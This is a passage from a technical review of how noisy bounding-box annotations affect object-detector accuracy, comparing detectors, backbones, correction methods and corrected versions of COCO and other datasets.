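Accuracy falls at an increasing rate across the four rows. AP50 falls by only 6.5%, while AP75 falls by almost a quarter, because a detection that is 10% off along both axes still counts as correct under AP50 but not under AP75. Checking a dataset with AP50 alone will therefore miss jitter damage until the boxes are very poor.

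Wang and colleagues checked whether the detectors were memorizing the errors. During training they also computed the loss against the original COCO boxes, without letting the network learn from it. The loss against the noisy boxes was always higher, and both losses kept falling. The predictions were therefore closer to the true boxes than to the ones the network trained on, as expected from the averaging argument. Their remedy uses these predictions to correct the boxes. They train a detector on the noisy boxes, replace each box with a weighted average of the annotation and the detector's several predictions for that object, and train a second detector on the new boxes. At $\gamma=0.1$ this raised FCOS from 33.6 to 35.6 on COCO's test images, compared with 38.9 when trained on clean boxes.

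### Coarse boxes drawn by people

Simulated noise might not resemble the mistakes careless annotators make, so Wang and colleagues had people redraw about 90,000 boxes in about 12,000 COCO images. Each box only had to be accurate enough for someone else to tell which object it marked. The annotators could see a marker for each object COCO had listed, so the new labels had almost the same missing boxes and wrong classes as the originals.

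| Training boxes (12,000 images) | AP50 | AP75 | AP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, original | 39.2 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| FCOS, coarse | 38.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, original | 42.9 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, coarse | 42.2 | 20.2 | 21.8 |

The detectors lost 7.0 and 6.4 per cent of their clean AP50:95. These losses are between those at the two simulated noise levels. AP75 fell by 11 per cent and AP50 by 2 per cent or less. For many uses this is a small loss in return for much quicker annotation, although these detectors were weak before the boxes were changed because they trained on a tenth of the images.

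The errors of hurried annotators were close to random noise, at least in this exercise. Measured against the original boxes, the errors in their coarse boxes were centred near zero and only weakly correlated between edges, and their spread grew roughly in proportion to the object's size.

### Random and biased errors

Now suppose all annotators draw their boxes too tight, with the right centre but 90% of the true width and height. These errors all point inward, so they don't cancel. The network can also reproduce them, because it can find a line 5% inside an object's outline in any image, and the box loss rewards it for doing so.

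A detector that perfectly copies training boxes with 90% of the true side lengths has an IoU of 0.81 with every true box. It passes the seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 and fails the three from 0.85 to 0.95. If it finds every object and raises no false alarms, its AP50 is 100, but its AP50:95 cannot exceed 70. More training data with the same bias only makes the detector copy it more exactly. The maximum AP50:95 is 90 for boxes with 95% of the true side lengths and 30 for boxes with 80%. At 70%, the IoU is 0.49, so AP50 and AP50:95 are both zero.

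Real detectors fall well below these ceilings because their own errors add to the bias. In *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the boxes that a trained Faster R-CNN predicted on COCO's validation images. Shrinking every box to 67% of its area (82% of each side) lowered AP50:95 from 36.7 to 5.1 and AP50 from 54.1 to 37.1. Enlarging the area by half lowered the scores by almost as much, and halving it reduced them to zero. Because the boxes were rescaled after training, the experiment imitates a detector that has learned a bias perfectly. A detector trained on shrunken boxes might learn the bias imperfectly, and its label assignment would also change.

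Even so, uniform rescaling reduced scores far more than random noise did at a similar IoU. In Liu and colleagues' 20% noise setting, a typical annotation had an IoU of about 0.68 with the true box, and Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clean score. A uniform rescaling that gives an accurate box an IoU of 0.67 left 14% of the clean score.

The bias has to be consistent to have this effect. If one box in ten, chosen at random, has sides 90% of their correct length and the rest are correct, the average edge error is 0.5% of the object's size and the median error is zero. Girshick's box loss pulls the prediction toward the average when errors are small and toward the median when they are large, so the network should largely ignore the few shrunken boxes. It could learn the error only if those boxes shared something visible, such as their class or a pattern in the image. Attacks that shrink boxes on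 purpose, covered later, have to overcome this limit.

It is less clear how often honest annotation is biased. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, argue that box errors depend on the annotator's fatigue and not on the image, so one correction can remove a dataset's average error. Their method enlarges and shrinks each box by a set number of pixels, then trains on whichever of the original, larger and smaller boxes best fits the prediction. This tolerates small errors in either direction, which helps with random noise, but it doesn't establish that the average error differs from zero. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the average error was close to zero for their annotators. Strafforello and colleagues found that people shown several boxes prefer ones that are too large, which could introduce a bias when annotators approve boxes drawn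 by a program.

Equipment is another source of misplaced boxes. Some drones carry an ordinary and a thermal camera, and annotators usually draw boxes on the images from only one of them. In *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the same object appears in a different place in the other image because the sensors differ and do not capture images at the same moment. A fast cyclist moves further between the two exposures than a pedestrian, so the error varies within one pair of images but is related to what they show. Zhang and colleagues say that methods for noisy boxes fail here because they rely on having many accurate ones. That reason does not hold in general, since Liu and colleagues disturbed every box and still recovered much of the loss, but their errors had no pattern for the network to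 learn.

### Why small objects suffer more

Shifting a box 2 pixels horizontally reduces its IoU with the original box to 0.96 if the box is 100 pixels wide, and to 0.67 if it is 10 pixels wide. Errors of a fixed number of pixels therefore reduce IoU far more for small objects.

In *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, Borji (2022) moved each of COCO's own validation boxes by one pixel in a random direction and submitted them as if they were a detector's predictions. AP50:95 fell by 1.7 per cent for large objects, 13.4 per cent for medium ones and 41.7 per cent for small ones, which COCO defines as those under 32 × 32 pixels in area. The experiment involved no training, so it measures only how strictly the benchmark scores small boxes.

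Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Robust Tiny Object Localization with Flows*, tested the effect in training by adding normally distributed errors to the centres of the training boxes in AI-TOD. The objects in this set of aerial images average 12.8 pixels across. With a standard deviation of 3 pixels, FCOS lost 40.0% of its AP overall and 66.7% on the two smallest size groups. Three pixels are 23% of an average object in AI-TOD and about 3% of an average object in COCO. The percentage for the very smallest objects is less reliable, because FCOS scores only 2.5 on them with the original boxes. Sun and colleagues also inspected 532 boxes in ten test images and judged 34.2% faulty, either loose or drawn around background.

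Label assignment and the loss both make box errors more harmful for tiny objects during training. An annotation error of a few pixels is more likely to push a tiny object's box below the matching threshold, and the regions that frame the object are then treated as background. According to *Scale-Aware Relay and Scale-Adaptive Loss for Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2025), box losses based on IoU also penalize tiny objects disproportionately for the same deviation. When annotations are noisy, part of that penalty comes from the annotator's errors.

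When the noise scales with the object, small objects suffer little or no more than large ones. In Liu and colleagues' 40% setting, Faster R-CNN lost 74 per cent of its clean score on small objects, 72 on medium ones and 69 on large ones. In Wang and colleagues' simulation at $\gamma=0.1$, FCOS lost 13 per cent in all three groups. With boxes that people drew coarsely, however, FCOS lost 11 per cent on small objects and 2 per cent on large ones, and Faster R-CNN lost 13 and 3. Annotators' errors apparently do not shrink quite in proportion to the objects, perhaps because nobody can place an edge much more precisely than a pixel or two. Simulations with proportional noise therefore probably understate how much careless annotation hurts detection of small objects.

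## Experiments that combine error types and compare detectors

Real datasets contain all four kinds of error at once, so it matters whether the errors together reduce accuracy more than the sum of their separate effects. Ryoo and colleagues tested this by applying class flips, box jitter, deletions and spurious boxes to the same COCO training set, with the stated noise rate applied to each error type. They call this setting Universal Noise Annotation.

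### All four errors on COCO

A "20%" mixture corrupts far more than 20% of the boxes. Ryoo and colleagues leave the mixing procedure to a supplement and give no total in the main text, but we can estimate it from the rates if the error types are applied independently. At rate $r$, a real box then avoids deletion, label flipping and jitter with probability $(1-r)^3$, which is 51% at $r=0.2$. The other 49% are missing, mislabeled, misplaced or some combination, and the dataset probably also has one spurious box for every five real ones. If the procedure never applied two errors to the same box, 60% of the real boxes would be faulty. When the rate is 40%, some boxes must get more than one error, because three separate types would need 120% of the boxes.

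The table gives Faster R-CNN's loss in points of AP50:95, from a clean score of 37.4.

| Rate per type | Separate losses added up | Loss from the mixture | Real boxes left intact (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 73% |
| 15% | 5.2 | 7.5 | 61% |
| 20% | 6.6 | 10.8 | 51% |
| 30% | not tested | 21.2 | 34% |
| 40% | not tested | 36.4 | 22% |

At 5% per type, the errors total about 20% of the number of real boxes, and the score drops by 1.7 points. A single error type at 20% lowers it by 1.65 points on average, so a light mixture does about as much harm as the same number of errors of one kind.

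When all four error types are present at 20% each, accuracy falls 64% more than the sum of the drops each type causes alone. Ryoo and colleagues conclude that the types act independently at low rates and reinforce each other at higher ones. Alternatively, any kind of corruption may do more harm per error as it accumulates, as jitter and deletion did in earlier experiments. The separate runs stop at 20%, so the comparison is between four lightly corrupted datasets and one heavily corrupted one. Runs with a single error type at 50% or more on COCO would help distinguish the two explanations.

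The mixture also changes which mistakes the detector makes. In the TIDE analysis, false alarms on background lowered AP50 by 7.2 points after training on the 20% mixture, compared with 4.0 after clean training. Missed objects lowered it by 9.7 points, compared with 8.0. No single type of annotation error at 20% had raised the loss from background false alarms above 4.0.

Part of this probably comes from deletions and flips multiplying. An unmistakable dog keeps both its box and its name with probability $(1-r)^2$, which is 0.64 at a rate of 20% and 0.36 at 40%. At 40%, the dog is more likely to be labeled background (0.40) than "dog". Background becomes the more common label at a rate of 38%, while deletion alone would have to reach 50%. Spurious boxes also make the names less reliable. For a class of average size at the 40% rate, about 36 of every 100 boxes named "dog" would show a dog,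 24 would show another object and 40 would show neither.

For the ideal learner of the theory, none of this should much change the ranking that determines AP. But Faster R-CNN's score fell from 16.2 at 30% to 1.0 at 40%, so by then it was evidently far from that ideal.

### Whether the losses add up elsewhere

Chadwick and Newman also combined jitter, spurious boxes and missing boxes on KITTI, but not class flips. The AP for cars fell from 0.629 to 0.457 at the 25% level and to 0.317 at 50%. These losses of 17.2 and 31.2 points are only slightly larger than the sums of the losses from each error type alone, 15.7 and 28.0. The excess is about as large as the differences that chance seems to produce between two of their runs.

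However, adding up points can miss reinforcement between error types. If each error type removed a fixed percentage of whatever accuracy the others had left, the three together would leave an AP of 0.386 at the 50% level. The measured AP was 0.317, 7 points lower. So the errors may reinforce each other on KITTI too, but much less than on COCO. With half the boxes missing and half of the rest displaced, a quarter of the real boxes are intact, roughly the share left in Ryoo and colleagues' 40% mixture. The KITTI detector kept half of its clean score, while Faster R-CNN on COCO kept 3%. But the KITTI mixture had no flipped labels and at most one spurious box per image, and its score covers a single class.

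Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report the most complete grid of mixtures in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*. They trained Faster R-CNN on VOC with class flips on up to 60% of the boxes and jitter on all of them. Jitter of 20% moves each coordinate by a random amount of up to 20% of the box's width or height. At 40%, the average annotation has an IoU of 0.45 with the true box. The table gives AP50 and, in brackets, the AP50 expected if the separate losses from class flips and jitter simply added up.

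| Jitter | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 75.5 | 70.7 (70.2) | 66.9 (66.6) | 61.2 (59.4) |
| 40% | 59.3 | 54.2 (54.0) | 50.0 (50.4) | 45.9 (43.2) |

Adding the separate losses from label flips and box jitter predicts the results for all six mixtures to within 3 points, and where the sum is off by more than a point, the detector did better than predicted. The two kinds of error therefore do not seem to reinforce each other, even when every box is misplaced and most have the wrong label.

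With 40% flips and 40% jitter on COCO, Li and colleagues' detector still reached an AP50 of 29.7, down from 54.5, so COCO itself does not explain the collapse in Ryoo and colleagues' experiment either. Ryoo and colleagues' Faster R-CNN scored 1.5 at their 40% rate, although they designed their jitter to be milder. Their mixture also had missing and spurious boxes, the two errors that confuse objects with background. That fits the change in the detector's mistakes, though the two teams' set-ups differ in other ways as well.

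### Correcting several errors at once

Wrong labels and misplaced boxes are harder to repair when they occur together, because a high classification loss, the usual warning sign, can come from either error. A program that corrects labels needs accurate boxes, and since Faster R-CNN's box corrections are specific to a class, a program that moves boxes needs the right labels.

Li and colleagues get around this by repairing the position first, without using the name. They train two classification heads (the final layers that name a region) on the same features, starting from different random weights. After a warm-up on the uncorrected annotations, the program shifts each box a small step in the direction that lowers

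$$\|p_1-p_2\|^2+0.1\,(p_1^{bg}+p_2^{bg})$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two heads' lists of class probabilities and $p^{bg}$ is the probability of background. The idea is that two heads agree most when the box frames exactly one object. The background term keeps the box from drifting to an empty patch on which both heads also agree. If both heads give background more than 90%, the program deletes the box as spurious.

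The second step corrects the class label. It averages the two heads' predictions with the annotated label, then raises each class's share to the power 2.5 and rescales the shares to sum to one. Suppose a dog is labeled "cat" and both heads give 0.9 to dog and 0.1 to cat. The average is 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, and the final label is 0.73 dog and 0.27 cat. The method then applies half of the box correction that the heads predict for the class with the largest share.

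Li and colleagues' method raised AP50 on VOC from 45.9 to 64.5 with 40% box jitter and 60% label flips. On COCO with 40% of each, it raised AP50 from 29.7 to 47.4 and AP50:95 from 10.3 to 21.2. AP50:95 with clean boxes was 31.4. Some of the gain does not come from repairing annotations, because the method also added 1.9 points on clean VOC annotations. Li and colleagues also chose its settings by testing on clean boxes held out from the training data, which is impossible for someone who has only faulty annotations.

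They also tested errors made by a detector. The detector was trained on a tenth of COCO's labeled images, had an AP50 of 40.5, and drew boxes on 123,000 unlabeled images. Ordinary training on those boxes produced an AP50 of only 41.5, and the correction method raised it to 46.5. *Noisy Annotation Refinement for Object Detection* (2021) addresses the same mixture of wrong class labels and misplaced boxes. It uses an extra pass through the network to separate the two errors and treats a high classification loss as the sign of a wrong label.

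Chadwick and Newman's co-teaching method, which discards individual objects with high loss, raised the AP at the 50% level from 0.317 to 0.605 on their combined errors. Discarding whole images with high loss raised it only to 0.368. Simply ranking objects by loss would not work, because both networks could then predict background everywhere and discard every real object as a labeling error. Chadwick and Newman therefore rank the classification loss on objects, the classification loss on background and the box loss separately.

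At the 25% level the method scored 0.666, above the 0.629 of ordinary training on clean boxes. They note that this result does not hold on other measures. As with class flips, the recovery suggests that much of the loss came from fitting wrong annotations, though there is again no score for co-teaching on clean boxes to compare with.

Methods built for a single error type can lower scores on a mixture. Ryoo and colleagues tested the correction method that Liu and colleagues designed for jitter, and it scored 1.0 to 1.9 points below ordinary training at every mixed error rate from 5 to 20%. Soft Teacher, which trains on pseudo-labels, raised the score by 0.3 points at 5% and by 2.4 at 20%, where the gain was less than a quarter of the loss the mixture had caused.

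### Detectors under the mixture

Ryoo and colleagues trained six detectors on the mixture for 12 epochs each, using ResNet-50 as the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS appeared earlier in this report. OHEM is Faster R-CNN with online hard example mining, which trains the second stage on the regions with the highest loss. ATSS is a one-stage detector that sets each box's overlap threshold according to how well the nearby anchors fit it. DINO is a later detector based on DETR that learns faster. The table gives AP50:95.

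| Detector | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Loss at 20%, per cent of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 33.1 | 26.6 | 16.2 | 1.0 | 29 |
| OHEM | 37.7 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 13.1 | 0.3 | 33 |
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 1.8 | 24 |
| FCOS | 36.5 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 23.4 | 9.0 | 19 |
| ATSS | 39.4 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 18 |
| DINO | 49.0 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 29.7 | 15.5 | 26 |

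Ryoo and colleagues conclude that one-stage detectors withstand mixed errors better than two-stage ones. This holds in their results from 20% upwards, but at 10% Faster R-CNN is still ahead of RetinaNet. At 30%, RetinaNet scores 0.9 points more than Faster R-CNN, while FCOS, which is also one-stage, scores 6.3 points more than RetinaNet despite having the same clean score. The number of stages therefore seems to matter less than how the detector decides which regions count as objects. FCOS uses no anchors and ATSS has no fixed threshold, so a displaced box is less likely to lose all its matches.

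DINO has the highest score in every column, and Ryoo and colleagues also call it robust at every rate. However, it started about 10 points ahead of the next best detector and lost more points at the 20% rate than any other. It also kept a smaller share of its clean score than FCOS and ATSS did until the 40% rate. DINO is the best choice for a dataset with errors because the final score matters most there, although ATSS is the design that resists errors best.

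The DETR family's advantage also depends on the kind of error, since Deformable DETR did worse than Faster R-CNN under the heavy jitter described earlier.

Online hard example mining (OHEM) is the clearest case of a technique that helps on clean data and hurts on faulty data. It scored 0.3 points above plain Faster R-CNN with clean annotations and 3.1 points below it at the 30% error rate. Wrong annotations produce high losses, so OHEM trains on them more often.

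### Backbones

The backbone matters about as much as the type of detector. Ryoo and colleagues kept Faster R-CNN and exchanged only the backbone:

| Backbone | Clean | 10% | 20% | Loss at 20%, per cent of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 26.6 | 29 |
| Deformable convolution | 41.4 | 36.6 | 27.4 | 34 |
| Swin Transformer | 41.2 | 37.9 | 32.2 | 22 |
| ConvNeXt | 43.0 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 19 |

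Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt reduces the loss from 29% to 19%, as much as replacing Faster R-CNN with FCOS does. Deformable convolution, which learns where in the image to look for each feature, gained 4 points on clean data but lost nearly all of that advantage at 20%. Ryoo and colleagues think this happens because it learns where to look from faulty boxes. The backbone with deformable convolution also produced more false detections on background than any other.

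They suggest that Swin, a transformer, resists errors because it relates distant parts of the image to each other. ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network, did even better, which weakens that explanation. But ConvNeXt uses several techniques from Swin, and both are newer designs that usually come with stronger pretraining, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

Ryoo and colleagues also interpret Swin's larger localization error as a trait of transformers. Measured with TIDE at the 20% rate, that error is 7.1 points for Swin and 5.8 for ResNet-50. But it is 7.0 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and was 7.0 for ResNet-50 trained on clean boxes. A detector can only misplace objects it has found, so ResNet-50's lower error at the 20% rate may mean only that it found fewer of them.

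### Why studies disagree about one-stage and two-stage detectors

Zhang and colleagues say two-stage detectors are inherently more robust, while Ryoo and colleagues favor one-stage detectors. Michielsen found the one-stage YOLOv8 more robust than Faster R-CNN to every error type except jitter. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different errors, training and measures of robustness.

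Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns only missing boxes. The random sampling that protects Faster R-CNN's first stage from missing boxes makes it more vulnerable to spurious ones. The loss includes nearly every anchor that matches a box, whether or not the box contains an object, but few background anchors. The first stage therefore trains on nearly every spurious box and on little of the background that would correct the resulting errors.

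Two results fit this account. False alarms on background lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 7.2 points at the 20% mixture and RetinaNet's by only 3.0. In Michielsen's thesis, small spurious boxes also hurt Faster R-CNN but barely affected YOLOv8 on the same dataset. But spurious boxes alone barely affected Faster R-CNN on COCO, so the sampling would have to do its damage in combination with other errors. Training RetinaNet on each COCO error separately would test this, but Ryoo and colleagues used Faster R-CNN for their separate runs.

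Zhang and colleagues credit random sampling for Faster R-CNN's advantage over RetinaNet, but the Faster R-CNN they tested used hard example mining in its second stage. Its lead disappeared when 65% of the boxes were missing, and plain Faster R-CNN might have kept the lead with even more boxes missing.

YOLOv8's lead in Michielsen's comparison may come from its COCO pretraining and longer training. Prior knowledge of what each class looks like should help most against class flips and spurious boxes, and those errors produced the large gaps between YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. With jitter, the two detectors declined almost identically. With missing boxes, Faster R-CNN lost 12% at the first step, but its losses at the 30% and 40% levels were within YOLOv8's range of variation.

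Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, injected errors into two road-traffic datasets and one chest X-ray dataset, then compared Faster R-CNN with two versions of the one-stage YOLOv3. They ran each setting 20 times, far more than other studies, and concluded that one-stage detectors are more robust in images with many objects.

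They measured robustness with their own score. It leaves out the objects that the detector trained on clean labels got wrong, halves the weight of a false alarm if the detector confused two related classes (a bus and a truck), and doubles it if the classes are unrelated (a person and a train). This score can show damage more clearly than mAP. When 10% of the boxes in the larger traffic set had the wrong class, one YOLOv3 model's mAP fell from 0.43 to 0.39, while its robustness score fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

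The conclusion about crowded images is less secure. It rests on three datasets with 7.2, 5.4 and 1.4 objects per image, which also differ in subject, size and number of classes. On the most crowded one, YOLOv3 was already ahead before any errors were added, with an mAP of about 43 against 34.6 for Faster R-CNN. On the X-rays, with 5.4 objects per image, Faster R-CNN had the highest scores. The "incorrect box" error in these experiments moves a box to a random place and shrinks it, which in effect deletes one box and adds a spurious one, so the results don't show how the detector families compare under jitter.

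Chan and colleagues obtained a steadier result by combining all three detectors by majority vote. This raised their score by an average of 34% over the individual models, although Faster R-CNN alone did better on one of the traffic sets. Their first trial also shows why it matters whether errors are counted per image or per box. They put one error into each of 10% of the training images, found no significant effect, and calculated that they had corrupted only 1.4% of the 83,609 boxes.

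Comparisons of detector families also tend to mix in differences in the loss function. Lin and colleagues describe the focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, but Chan and colleagues used it as their example of a robust one. It lowered Faster R-CNN's clean mAP on the larger traffic set from 34.6 to 30.6 and was the least effective of their three remedies, though it did relatively better at higher error rates. Michielsen reports that Adhikari and colleagues found the focal loss suffers more than the plain logarithmic loss from heavy jitter, but that a larger $\gamma$ makes one-stage detectors more robust. Giving less weight to outliers does not always help either. With 65% of training boxes deleted, Zhang and colleagues' RetinaNet scored 55.3 with a loss that does this and 59.8 with the focal loss.

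Newer work has not yet removed these confounds. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies Chadwick and Newman's idea to YOLO detectors and to boxes drawn by vision-language models, selecting examples by YOLO's own loss. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* covers a more current range of detectors (YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a fast descendant of DETR) but trains them differently. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR mostly use their software library's default settings with an initial learning rate of 0.00001, while Faster R-CNN trains for 50 epochs from an initial rate of 0.001. A fair test of the families would give them the same pretrained backbone, put equal effort into tuning each one's training schedule, and repeat the experiment for every error type several times.

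## Training on real annotation errors and on corrected labels

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program corrupted the boxes by a fixed rule. Annotators tend to make mistakes where an object is small, half hidden or hard to name, so a 20% rate of real errors may not do the same harm as a 20% rate of injected ones. Some researchers have therefore trained detectors twice on the same images, once with the original annotations and once with corrected ones. These comparisons show the harm of realistic errors, but they can't isolate one error type at a known rate, because correcting a dataset adds, removes, moves and relabels boxes all at once.

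### Where annotators go wrong

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* gives the most detailed count of real errors. It describes a second annotation of COCO's validation images, KITTI, PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes (another set of street scenes). Some annotators marked every object they could find, others drew a box around each marked object, and at least eleven people voted on each object's class. The table gives the number of errors in the original annotations per 100 original boxes. The "clear objects" columns count only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class got a probability of at least 0.8 from the vote.

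| Dataset | Missing, all | Misplaced, all | Wrong class, all | Missing, clear objects | Misplaced, clear objects | Wrong class, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| KITTI | 57.4 | 18.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| PASCAL VOC | 11.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Wrong class labels are rare in every dataset, although class flips degraded detectors more than any other error in most of the injection experiments. Missing boxes are the most common error when all objects are counted, but most of them are for small or doubtful objects. Among clear objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones on three of the four datasets.

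The original rules allow some of the missing boxes. COCO lets annotators cover a dense group with a single "crowd" box, and KITTI marks some areas as "don't care" regions where nobody drew boxes. Experts who reviewed 600 COCO images found that 13% of the objects had no box, not far from Wu and colleagues' estimate of 17%.

The omissions are also very uneven. The number of boxed carrots in COCO's validation images went from 371 to 2,039 and the number of apples from 239 to 1,186, but the number of cats went from 202 to 200. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by largely the same group, found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or inaccurate, and many of the boxes it added were small. Because of this unevenness, real omissions should lower AP more per missing box than random deletion does. Only a test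 set with complete boxes can show the difference, because if the test images lack boxes for the same small objects, most of the harm doesn't appear in the score.

Real errors are also harder for a program to find than simulated ones. The best of the methods compared on COCO ranked a detector's unmatched predictions by score. It caught 51% of the errors, and 38% of its proposals were right. A method that looks for high losses caught 31%, with 14% of its proposals right. Penquitt and colleagues report that existing methods missed up to 66% of the errors on KITTI's pedestrians. A detector usually finds an object whose box was deleted at random, but it tends to miss the same faint objects that annotators missed.

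### The same images with flawed and corrected boxes

The cleanest comparison uses photographs of wheat. The first release of the Global Wheat Head Detection dataset had inaccurate training boxes for about 20% of the wheat heads. The second release corrected those boxes and left the rest unchanged. Liu and colleagues, whose method for correcting jittered boxes appeared earlier, trained on each version separately and tested on the same images. They measured average domain accuracy, which this benchmark uses in place of mAP.

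| Detector | Validation: flawed boxes | Validation: corrected boxes | Test: flawed boxes | Test: corrected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.608 | 0.632 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| RetinaNet | 0.607 | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.503 |

Faster R-CNN lost 3.8 per cent of its clean score on the validation images and 0.4 per cent on the test images. RetinaNet lost 2.4 and 1.8 per cent. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but Liu and colleagues also trained six modified versions of these detectors on both releases. The corrected boxes gave the higher score in all eight cases on both sets of images, by an average of 0.016 on the validation images and 0.009 on the test images. The real errors therefore probably do lower scores, but only slightly. The loss is no larger than the 5.3 per cent of AP50:95 that Faster R-CNN lost on COCO when Ryoo and colleagues jittered 20 per cent of the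 boxes, though the two scores measure different things.

Liu and colleagues' method scored 0.639 on the validation images when trained on the flawed boxes, higher than plain Faster R-CNN trained on the corrected ones. It scored 0.658 when trained on the corrected boxes, so correcting them still helped.

*The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, 2022) describes a much larger correction. Trained annotators with detailed guidelines redrew the boxes for five classes in about 80,000 COCO images and five classes in 5,000 Open Images photographs, which increased the number of boxes by 44% on COCO and 47% on Open Images. Ma and colleagues then trained and tested detectors on every combination of original and new labels. The table gives Faster R-CNN's mAP.

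| Training labels | Test labels | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| New | Original | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original | New | 30.9 | 42.6 |
| New | New | 32.7 | 46.5 |

Training Faster R-CNN on the new labels instead of the original ones raises its score on the new test labels by 1.8 points on COCO and 3.9 on Open Images, and lowers its score on the original test labels by 1.4 and 3.8 points. Ma and colleagues compare the first row with the last and conclude that the new labels lowered performance on COCO and raised it on Open Images. But both training and test labels change between those rows, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training labels.

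All five detectors tested on Open Images behave this way. On COCO, the other three detectors with usable results gained nothing from training on the new labels, even when evaluated on the new test labels.

A detector mostly learns the conventions of its training labels, so a test set labeled under the same conventions favors it. On COCO, for example, the guidelines required boxes around body parts, reflections and people in posters, and Faster R-CNN's AP for the class "person" fell from 51.6 to 42.4 between the first and last rows. On Open Images, the guidelines excluded reflections and small body parts and recommended at most 15 boxes per class in an image, and the AP for people rose from 17.6 to 45.9. Neither set of rules is the correct one. For driving data, *the inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* compares three versions of the annotations because any criteria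 are partly arbitrary.

Testing on a third set of labels, made independently of both training sets, reduces this problem. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) uses a model to correct COCO's labels and tests the resulting detectors on Sama-COCO, a separate human re-annotation. Faster R-CNN's AP was 34.3 when trained on the original boxes and 35.4 when trained on the corrected ones, a relative gain of 3 per cent. On small objects it rose from 19.6 to 21.2, or 8 per cent, which fits the finding that annotators mostly miss small objects. Sama-COCO may still share some conventions with the corrected set, such as boxing members of a crowd one by one.

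Results on other corrected versions of COCO are mixed. In *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022), Faster R-CNN scored very similarly whether trained on Sama-COCO or the original labels. It scored highest when trained on labels with a program's suggested corrections, but that set has 4.1 million boxes, more than four times as many as COCO, so training on it is more like training on pseudo-labels than on repaired labels. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) covers refined object outlines instead of boxes, and reports that models trained on them learned faster and outscored larger models trained on the original outlines.

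### Labels drawn by a program

Chadwick and Newman injected errors into KITTI and also trained on an automatically labeled driving dataset. They ran an existing detector on images from a wide-angle camera and from a zoom lens beside it, then copied the distant detections from the zoom images into the wide-angle images. The resulting labels for 17,553 training frames contain several kinds of errors. In one frame the car directly ahead has no box, and in another a road sign is labeled as a vehicle.

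A detector trained on these labels reached an AP of 0.528 on 5,015 test frames with automatic labels, and 0.302 on a subset of those frames with hand-drawn labels. The two test sets differ, so the drop of 0.226 does not measure the harm of automatic labeling. The person who labeled the subset could see the zoom-lens images and boxed many very small vehicles, which are hard for any detector to find. The automatic test labels also share the training labels' systematic errors. If the labeling program mistakes a certain kind of sign for a vehicle in both sets, a detector that has learned the mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it. Chadwick and Newman trained no detector on hand-drawn labels for these frames, so their results do not show how much the automatic training labels reduced accuracy.

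Discarding whole images with a high loss lowered the AP from 0.528 to 0.517 on the automatic test labels but raised it from 0.302 to 0.321 on the hand-drawn ones. Differences of this size could be chance, but errors shared by the training labels and the automatic test labels would also produce this reversal, because a detector that avoids copying the program's mistakes loses points wherever the test labels contain them. Discarding single objects raised the AP on both sets of test labels, to 0.555 and 0.327.

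### Errors in the test labels

The standard benchmarks also have errors in their test labels, and every curve in the earlier sections depends on those labels. If a real dog has no box in the test set, detecting it counts as a false alarm. Suppose a perfect detector is tested on a set missing 13% of its boxes. If the unboxed objects are spread evenly through the detector's ranking, about 87% of detections count as correct at every point in it, and AP is 87 instead of 100. If the detector scores the unboxed objects lowest, the false alarms come at the end of the ranking and AP barely falls.

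*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* measures the effect by scoring the same detectors on the original and the new test labels. The new labels include only objects with a class probability of at least 0.8. The table gives each detector's AP50:95 on the original labels, then on the new ones. Grounding DINO, the last detector listed, takes class names as text and can search for classes without special training.

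| Dataset | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8-L | RT-DETR-L | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 47.1 → 43.1 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 56.9 → 52.1 |
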